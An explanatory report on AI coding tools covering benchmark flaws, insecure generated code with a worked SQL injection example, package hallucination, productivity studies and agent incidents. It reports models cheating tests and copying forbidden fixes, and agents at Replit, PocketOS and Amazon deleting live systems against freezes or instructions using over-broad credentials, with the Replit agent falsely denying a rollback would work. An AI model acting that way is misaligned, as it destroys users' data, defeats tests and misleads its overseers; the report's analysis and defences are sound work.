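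Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for somebody who wants working software, because a program that only satisfies the tests is of no use to them. But this rule may underestimate what the model could have done if it had tried to solve the task properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Someone worried about what a model might be able to do therefore has reason to consider the higher estimates too.

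### The ranking of models

Despite these flaws, better models generally score higher. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* analyses the results of 134 systems on all 500 tasks. It gives each system an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and predicts the chance of success from the difference between them. On held-out results, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.941. Systems that solve hard tasks therefore usually solve the easy ones too, which is consistent with the benchmark measuring a fairly consistent ability. This does not prove that the ability is useful, since memory of public code could also produce a consistent ranking.

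Flawed tests affect every model, so they distort comparisons less than they distort scores. When Wang and colleagues removed every patch that behaved differently from the developers' fix, the scores of the three tools fell by 14 to 19 points. The tools stayed in the same order, but the gap between the lower two shrank from 7.2 points to 2.2. The top three models in Vals AI's ranking are separated by only 0.8 points, or four tasks, which is too little to choose between them.

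The models also improved by measures beyond the benchmark's own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote many more patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet that both passed the tests and satisfied METR's maintainers. Progress by the maintainers' standard may have been about 10 percentage points a year slower than progress on the tests, but METR considers the evidence for this weak. When only the leading model of each period is counted, the difference shrinks to about 4 points a year and is not statistically significant. In Vals AI's test, GPT-5 solved 26% of the 42 tasks classed as one to four hours of work, and Claude Opus 5 solved 90%. Contamination may explain some of that increase but is unlikely to explain all of it, since most of these fixes were already public years before GPT-5 came out.

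*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists newer versions of SWE-bench for other programming languages, for issues that include images and for adding new features. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models, and wants the tasks kept private. This would avoid public answers and tests that developers wrote for a different purpose, but it costs much more than collecting tasks from GitHub.

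Some of SWE-bench Pro's tasks use code that belongs to companies, and Scale keeps these tasks private. Morph reports that the model Muse Spark 1.1 led both of Scale's rankings, with 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private ones. The private tasks may be harder for reasons besides being private, but most companies' code is private too, so the lower score is probably the better guide for them.

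## Generated code that works but is insecure

Functional tests like those in SWE-bench miss many security flaws, because the flaws don't change how the program behaves on the tested inputs. They appear only with inputs the programmer didn't expect, and attackers look for such inputs. A model can therefore score well on functional tests and still write programs that leak their users' data.

### A query that passes its test

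For example, a website might use the name a visitor types to look up a user's email address in a database. The program has to combine that name with a fixed command in SQL, the language the database uses.

```python
# Insecure: pastes the visitor's text into the command
def find_email(db, name):
    query = "SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

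# Corrected: sends the visitor's text separately
def find_email(db, name):
    query = "SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()

# Functional test: both versions pass
assert find_email(db, "anna") == [("anna@example.com",)]
```

Now suppose a visitor enters `x' OR '1'='1` as the name. In the insecure version, the quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command:

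```sql
SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

Because 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every user, and the database returns everyone's address. This attack is called SQL injection. The corrected version treats the entire text as a name and finds no user with that name. A security test would enter the same text and check that the function returns nothing.

The insecure version also fails for a user called O'Brien, because the apostrophe makes the command invalid. A functional test with that name would have exposed the flaw by luck. Other flaws never change the output. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a password check that a coding agent wrote for Django, the website framework. The check gave the right answers, but it returned at once when an account had no usable password. Django's own version does a dummy calculation in that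 case, so every check takes about the same time. With the agent's version, an attacker could time the responses and work out which usernames exist.

### Copilot in 2021

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic study of the problem. It tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. The researchers wrote 89 scenarios, most of them short unfinished programs in which a simple solution could easily contain a well-known weakness. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each and discarded those that would not compile. About 40% of the remaining 1,689 programs were vulnerable.

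That figure applies to risky situations, so the share for all of Copilot's code was probably lower. But the team checked each program only for the weakness its scenario was about, and counted that weakness only if it was definitely present. They also did not test whether the programs worked, so a program that did not work could count as secure.

Pearce and colleagues point out that Copilot produces the most likely continuation of the preceding code, which is not necessarily the best one. Copilot learned from public code, some of which is insecure.

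### Benchmarks that attack the finished program

Newer benchmarks test the same program for both function and security. In *BaxBench* (Vero et al., 2025), a model writes the server side of 28 web applications, each in 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The benchmark software starts each program, runs functional tests, and then attacks it. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, wrote working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against around half of each model's working programs.

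A program that withstands every attack in a test may still have flaws that nobody tested for. To check how much this matters, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, had GPT-5 write new functional tests and attacks for the same 28 applications. Among 2,227 programs that passed both sets of functional tests, the new attacks exposed flaws in more than twice as many as the experts' attacks had. The team inspected all 71 new attacks by hand and judged only one unsound.

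The new attacks also missed 164 programs that the experts' attacks had caught, mostly because they did not check for passwords stored in readable form. Each set of tests therefore overestimates security, and a benchmark that used both would give lower scores than either set alone.

The team then used the same method to create 40 new applications. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best on them.

| Test set | Working programs | Working and secure programs |
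|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 81% | 60% |
| 40 new applications | 83% | 36% |
| The 10 hardest of these | 83% | 25% |

Between the first row and the last, the functional score hardly changed, while the security score fell by more than half. The hardest applications accept about five kinds of request on average, compared with about two in BaxBench, so an attacker has more places to try. The figures leave out attacks that overload a program because von Arx and colleagues found tests for these often unreliable.

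### Adding features to existing projects

Most professional programmers work on existing software, where an agent must fit its code into thousands of files. Zhao and colleagues built the SusVibes benchmark for this situation. The name refers to vibe coding, in which people describe the software they want and barely check the code.

Each task in the benchmark starts from a security fix in an open-source project. The team went back to the version before the fix, removed the flawed feature, and had a language model describe, without mentioning security, what the feature should do. An agent then has to write the feature from that description. The project's older tests check whether it works, and the tests the developers added with the fix check whether it is secure. Because some of those tests might reject a good alternative solution, people reviewed them all and rewrote the ones that depended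 on one particular solution. The benchmark has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness.

Claude 4 Sonnet, working through a tool called SWE-agent, had the highest functional score. Its code worked for 57.0% of the tasks (about 106) but was also secure for only 11.8% (22). A user who accepted every working solution would have added a vulnerability about four times out of five.

Models that were better at writing working code did not always write more secure code. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when Zhao and colleagues compared four models on only the tasks that all four had solved, 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, versus 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

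### Scores of models from 2026

Endor Labs, a company that sells code-security products, runs the SusVibes tasks on commercial agents and tells them to follow security best practices. The first two rows below come from the company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the others from Compagna (2026), *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model and agent | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
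|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude Code | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |

Nearly all the improvement from the first model to the second was in producing code that worked. In April, *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) concluded that agents were not getting better at writing safe code. By September, the share of secure solutions had roughly tripled, so that conclusion was out of date. Still, more than half of the best model's working solutions failed a security test.

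Some agents copied the original security fix from the project's version history instead of working out their own. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 163 of 200 tasks, although its instructions forbade it. Endor Labs therefore removes a solution if a language model judges that the agent copied it or remembered it from training.

Counting remembered solutions changes the ranking. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reports security scores of 46.4% for Opus 5 and 41.3% for Fable 5.1 with those solutions included. Without them, Fable 5.1 is ahead. The lower figures, which exclude remembered solutions, are the better guide for a company that writes new software, because there is no old fix to remember.

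Endor Labs has an interest in showing that generated code needs checking. It also excludes a few tasks whose tests it considers too strict, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues. But it got similar results when it reran part of an earlier version of their experiment. For Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent, it found 55.0% working and 7.5% secure, compared with their 61.0% and 10.5%.

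*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) reports similar results from a separate test of 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, wrote working code for 91.1% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 25.1%. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 89.1% and 24.7%. About 28% of each model's working code was therefore secure, close to the 30% that Endor Labs found for GPT-5.6 Sol.

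Access to the surrounding code may help some models write more secure code. On the same 52 scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol's security score rose from 23.1% when it wrote a single function to 42.3% when it worked in a whole project. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score stayed near 25%. A project often contains safe ways of handling passwords or file names that a model can copy, but perhaps not every model searches for them.

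### Asking for secure code

The obvious remedy is to ask the model to write secure code. The tests described above already included a general reminder to do this, so Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger reminders with Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Instruction | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder about security | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| First choose the likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
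| Avoid the weakness this task is known to invite | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid increased the number of secure solutions by only about six in 186 tasks. When the agent had to choose the types itself, it listed about seven per task, although most tasks had only one, and it still often missed the right one. Some previously secure solutions also stopped working, perhaps because the agent concentrated on security and overlooked part of what the feature had to do.

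Warnings may work better for small, self-contained programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a run on BaxBench's 28 applications that used warnings matched to the flaws the benchmark tests for. In one framework, 27 programs worked and 23 of those also withstood the attacks, although seven of the 28 did not complete all the security tests. The score is high, but an ordinary user does not know in advance which attacks to warn about.

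*SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, found that a security prompt mainly improved programs that already worked but were insecure. Another method had the highest share of secure programs among those that worked, but often because it broke working programs. In an invented example, a model writes 80 working programs, 20 of them secure, so the secure share is 25%. If a new method breaks 40 of the insecure ones, the share rises to 50%, but the user has no more secure programs. The share of all tasks with a working and secure solution would stay the same in this example, and is harder to inflate.

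The survey found that current models broadly understand security concepts, but they seem not to use all of this knowledge when they write code. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that agents that write insecure code usually fail to plan and test for unstated security requirements. It proposes training agents to plan and test for security as well as to write code.

One of Fable 5.1's successes is an example of such planning. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, once let anyone on the network read its error log, which could contain sensitive data. The agent had to rewrite that feature. Before changing anything, it read the code for logins and serving files, and found that files served in the simplest way bypassed the login check. It then made the log accessible only after login. Compagna chose this case because no other combination of model and agent had solved it, so it is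 far from typical.

### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public registries where almost anyone can publish. Language models sometimes recommend a nonexistent package because its name sounds right for the task.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended were invented. For one small Qwen model, the share was nearly half. The overall rate would have been 32.3% if modules that come with Python, and so need no download, had been wrongly counted as invented.

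These rates do not apply to the large commercial models. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that Spracklen and colleagues, who published one of the first large studies of the problem, and Krishna and colleagues both found that the rate depends on the model, its size and the programming language.

An invented package name normally causes an error that the developer notices at once, because there is nothing to download. But if an attacker publishes a harmful package under that name, the developer's computer downloads the attacker's code without that error. If the package also does what the developer wanted, the program may pass its functional tests.

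Models can invent the same package name for many users, and *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that attackers could register the names that recur most often. A name invented only once is of little use to an attacker, so the risk depends on how often names recur as well as on how often models invent them. A model that invents few packages could still be dangerous if it keeps inventing the same ones.

Retrieval, in which software looks up relevant information and adds it to the model's prompt, reduced the rate in the eight-model test from 24.7% to 11.5%. Some other methods increased it. Checking each name against a list of real packages while the model is writing prevents the error, but a list of everything in the public registry will include any harmful package that an attacker has already published there. A company can avoid this by allowing only packages that somebody has reviewed.

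### Exposed data and the missing comparison with people

The benchmarks count flaws in test programs, not leaks of real people's data. Citing a Databricks blog post, Zhao and colleagues mention reports of vibe-coded software with faulty logins and secret access keys in plain text, and say attackers have already exploited some of these flaws. They did not investigate the incidents themselves.

It is hard to prove that generated code caused a particular leak. Investigators would have to find the flaw the attacker used and check the project's history to see whether a model or a person wrote the faulty lines. Even if a model wrote them, a person may have told it to switch off a login check during testing and forgotten to restore it. A leak from an application built mostly by AI may also have a cause unrelated to the code, such as a stolen password.

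People write insecure code too. The flaw in Home Assistant dates from 2018 or earlier, before coding agents existed, and every SusVibes task comes from a mistake by human developers. This makes SusVibes unsuitable for comparing agents with people. The researchers excluded every feature that people got right the first time, so the original developers' first versions would all fail the security tests, and an agent that scores 11.8% appears to do better than they did.

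Pearce and colleagues did not ask programmers to complete their scenarios either, so the 40% figure doesn't show whether Copilot was worse than the people it assisted. A fair comparison would have programmers and agents write the same new features from the same instructions, then run the same security tests on both sets of programs.

Even if agents are as careful as people, the number of flaws could rise. If one feature in ten has a flaw, a team that writes 20 features a month adds two flaws, and a team that uses agents to write 100 adds ten. The second team would need to review five times as much code to catch the same share of flaws. Many vibe coders do not review their code, and some would not recognise SQL injection in it.

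## How developers judge the help they get from coding assistants

Programmers who check generated code can still misjudge it, much as doctors in the earlier experiments accepted wrong advice from AI tools. Programmers can also misjudge how much time an assistant saves them. Researchers study both kinds of misjudgment by comparing developers' beliefs with the flaws in their finished code and the time the work took.

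### Confidence in insecure code

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues reported one of the first controlled experiments on that question. They gave 47 people, mostly students, short programming tasks in which security mistakes are easy to make. They randomly assigned 33 participants to have access to an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the internet. The table shows the share of participants whose solution had no security mistakes.

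| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message with a digital key | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a person to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

Participants with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. In the database task, 36% of them wrote code that was open to SQL injection. For participants without the assistant, the paper gives 7% in its text but 21% in its detailed results, so the size of the difference is unclear. The study is often cited, but when the team combined all five tasks and allowed for experience, the assistant's effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

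On every task, participants with the assistant rated their own solutions as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. Among those with the assistant, people who wrote insecure solutions trusted it more than people who wrote secure ones. In the file task, their average trust ratings were 4.0 and 1.5, respectively. Trust may have led people to check less, or people who knew little about security may have both trusted the assistant more and made more mistakes.

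One participant's work on the signing task shows how a flaw can survive checking. The assistant's code was missing a line that loads a library, which the participant identified from the error message and added. The participant then wrote functional tests and submitted the insecure code after it passed them.

### Studies that found no such harm

Other experiments have mostly not found that assistants make code less secure. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) summarise two of them in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. Sandoval and colleagues found that students with an assistant introduced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without one. Asare and colleagues found that programmers wrote more secure code with GitHub Copilot than without it on the harder of two problems, and about equally secure code on the easier one.

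Jost and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 159 developers, mostly freelancers, who built part of a website with user accounts. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini and one used the paid version. Among the solutions that worked, average security scores were 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5, in that order. The differences were not statistically significant, though a modest benefit is still possible. About 40% of the developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% and 20% in the two Gemini groups. More than 90% in every group left the site open to an attack in which another website sends requests in a logged-in user's name. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code.

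Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professionals attempt one task with Copilot and another without it. Copilot helped them write working code. On the harder task, which was to connect a program to a user's Gmail account, 20 of 22 succeeded with Copilot and 10 of 22 without it. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot, although the researchers had told participants that security would be evaluated.

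Few participants noticed that their solution was insecure. They said so in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overconfidence is therefore common among programmers who work without an assistant, and using one may add little to it.

Only two participants deliberately asked Copilot about security. One asked it to review working code, received useful advice and then ended the task without following it. The other asked for a second check, and Copilot corrected a serious flaw in its earlier answer. When the researchers later added a request for a security review to the saved conversations, Copilot replaced an outdated or unspecified encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases. It added a missing check of the server's identity in only 42% of cases, and it did not mention several flaws in the Gmail task.

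### METR's experiment on speed

Developers also judge how much faster an assistant makes them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this judgement in a randomised experiment for METR. They recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks from those projects, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

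The table applies the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the experiment | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

AI made the developers 19% slower, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After months of using the tools, they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

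Random assignment allows a causal claim here. If developers had chosen when to use AI, they might have used it for tedious but easy tasks, and AI would have seemed to save time even if it had no effect. A coin flip gives easy and hard tasks the same chance of landing in each group. Each developer also worked under both conditions, so differences in skill largely cancel out. Because developers described the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look productive by splitting one task into three.

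The experiment has weaknesses. The sample was small, with sixteen developers, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. They knew which condition they were in and reported their own working times. An expert who knows a million-line project well also has less to gain from an assistant than a newcomer does. Becker and colleagues say the result does not rule out that AI is useful in other settings, or that later models would speed up the same developers.

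### The changed estimate in 2026

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. When they could use AI, the returning developers finished tasks 18% faster (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and the new developers 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include no effect, but the slowdown METR found in 2025 no longer holds even for the original developers.

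METR considers its new data very weak evidence about the size of the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

A hypothetical example shows how leaving tasks out of an experiment can distort its estimate of the time AI saves. A developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% of the total time. She keeps three of the five tasks where AI helps out of the experiment because she does not want to risk having to do them without AI. On the seven tasks she submits, AI saves only 14%.

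METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. A participant in the first experiment describes similar behaviour in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, so the 19% slowdown may also partly reflect which tasks people submitted. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a speedup of about 20%, but its assumptions were deliberately chosen to favour high values.

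Time is also becoming harder to measure. Some developers start an agent on one task and work on another while they wait, so they cannot easily say how long either task took.

### Twice as many changes at one company

Studies of company records avoid the problem of people who refuse to work without AI, but they lack random assignment. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from a software company whose technology chief asked staff in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

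The company reached the target after ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. The share that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which suggests that developers did not meet such a target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The gains also began when each developer started using AI tools, not on the date of the announcement. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept rising over the following months.

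AI's share of the doubling is less certain, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had raised output by 46%. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, because it paid for AI tools without limits and had many new projects.

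### Much more code, slightly more software

Merging a change is only one step toward a product that somebody uses. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

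| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that humans still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither easily replaces the other.

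In a simplified version of their model, with equal weight on code C and human effort H, output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26% unless people also did more or AI took over some of their work.

The number of releases can understate progress. If a team publishes one release a month and AI raises the number of changes it merges from 20 to 40, each release contains twice as many improvements, but the number of releases stays the same. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose overall, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

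METR's slowdown, the doubling at one company and the 30% rise in releases can all be correct because the researchers measured different things. METR timed tasks that developers had defined in advance, He and colleagues counted changes per month, and Demirer and colleagues counted published versions. A developer who supervises several agents can finish more changes in a month even if no single task takes less of her time.

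The settings differ too. METR's first experiment used early-2025 tools on large, mature projects. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. None of these measures reflects the value of the new code.

### Review as the volume grows

At the same company, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The table applies He and colleagues' figures to every 100 pull requests in the earlier period. The numbers are approximate.

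| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers made up for some of this, and the share of pull requests they checked rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures do not show how many flaws got through, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and some unreviewed changes were probably trivial.

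The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed steady, which is somewhat reassuring. But this measure would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet, and He and colleagues say they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, cites less favourable data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than individual output. Faros AI is a vendor, and its figures do not establish that generated code caused the incidents.

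Open-source projects also seem to check some generated code lightly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from people with little previous involvement in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, whereas the opposite was true of code written by people alone. Newcomers' AI-assisted changes probably need more checking, since a newcomer may know neither the project nor the generated code well.

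Labelling code as AI-generated might not make reviewers more careful. In an experiment reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), developers reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. The author's job title influenced their ratings, but a note that the author had used AI did not.

Review matters more when programmers write less of the code themselves. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) found that engineers with different amounts of experience now think about security mainly when they review code and less while they write it. A flaw may therefore go unnoticed if nobody reads the code closely. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, which shows that careful reading finds faults that tests miss. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for the coverage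 and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review.

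## Coding agents that deleted live databases

A reviewer can reject a coding agent's bad pull request before it reaches the live software. But agents also run commands, which take effect immediately. An agent with access to a company's production database, the live one its customers depend on, can delete it before anyone reads the command.

### A deletion during a code freeze

Replit's platform lets people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing the platform and posting about it on social media. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Fortune reported that the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

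When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent said it had run commands without permission and had panicked when some queries returned nothing. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, while *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) states that the platform's rollback restored the data. Both accounts can be true if Lemkin started the rollback himself.

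The account of the conversation with the agent comes from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is probably the most important change, because the agent was doing development work and did not need to change live data.

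The agent's statement that it panicked is weak evidence of why it deleted the database. A language model asked why it did something writes a plausible answer, which may not describe what led to the command. The agent's false statement about the rollback could have done more harm than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and given up on recovering the data.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. It kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he wrote before he knew whether Railway could recover the data.

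| 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, April 24 | An agent deletes the storage volume that holds the production database, in one call that takes nine seconds | Crane; Railway confirms the call |
| Saturday, April 25 | PocketOS runs on a three-month-old backup, and its customers lack recent bookings | Crane |
| Saturday, over 30 hours after the deletion | Crane publishes his post, still without an answer from Railway about recovery | Crane |
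| Sunday, April 26 | Railway restores the data | Crane and Railway |
| Tuesday, April 28 | Railway explains the incident and announces a 48-hour delay for such deletions | Railway |

The agent was working in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it had a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for tests. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the token had the widest possible scope.

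Sources differ on the damage mainly because they describe different days. On Saturday Crane believed three months of bookings were gone. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, still reports significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. But *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive confirmed that the data had been recovered. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

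The recovery took 30 minutes from when Crane and the chief executive made contact on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. The 30-hour figure is roughly the time between the deletion and Crane's post. The data loss was temporary, but on Saturday morning the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

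### Amazon's Kiro and a 13-hour outage

In mid-December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, was down for 13 hours after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four unnamed people who said the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Neither the newspaper nor Amazon mentions any lost data.

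Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, not AI. An engineer's role had broader access than it should have, and Amazon argues the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which lets customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. It called the newspaper's claim of a second event that affected AWS "entirely false". Yet it had earlier told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected any AWS service that customers use.

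Amazon disputes the cause of the December outage but does not deny that Kiro was involved. Its explanation and the newspaper's could both be true, since an engineer can give an agent too much access and the agent can then misuse it. Only Amazon's internal review could show whether Kiro deleted the environment without being told to, and Amazon has not published it.

A few months later, Amazon's retail business, which is separate from AWS, called its engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. The briefing note for the meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of several factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

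### Actions, permissions, backups and confirmation

Four separate things decide whether an agent's mistake becomes a disaster.

| | Replit | PocketOS | AWS, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | Deleted a database during a freeze | Deleted a volume to fix a credential problem | Deleted and recreated an environment |
| Permissions | A development agent could change live data | The token covered the whole account | The engineer's role was too broad |
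| Backups | The rollback worked | The customer's backups were on the deleted volume, but Railway had others elsewhere | No data loss reported |
| Confirmation | Only an instruction to the agent | None for calls from programs | No second person had to approve |

Better models might make the first cause rarer, but instructions alone did not prevent it. Lemkin had declared a freeze, and Crane says that his project's rules and Cursor's instructions both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked.

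Narrower permissions would have helped in all three cases. Crane complained that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one project or even one environment, but he conceded that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have stopped the deletion.

A backup on the same volume as the database helps if somebody overwrites a table by mistake, but deleting the volume deletes the backup too. Kaya and colleagues describe a similar case from February 2026. An agent moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club relied on an outdated record of what was running and deleted the production database with its automatic snapshots. AWS recovered the data a day later from a snapshot it had kept internally. As at PocketOS, the data survived only because the hosting company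 held a copy that the agent could not reach.

Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests having the user type the volume's name or approve the operation by text message or email. An agent could probably type the name too, so approval through a separate channel seems safer. Railway already delayed deletions made in its dashboard by 48 hours, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Railway has now extended the delay to those requests, so customers can undo them too.

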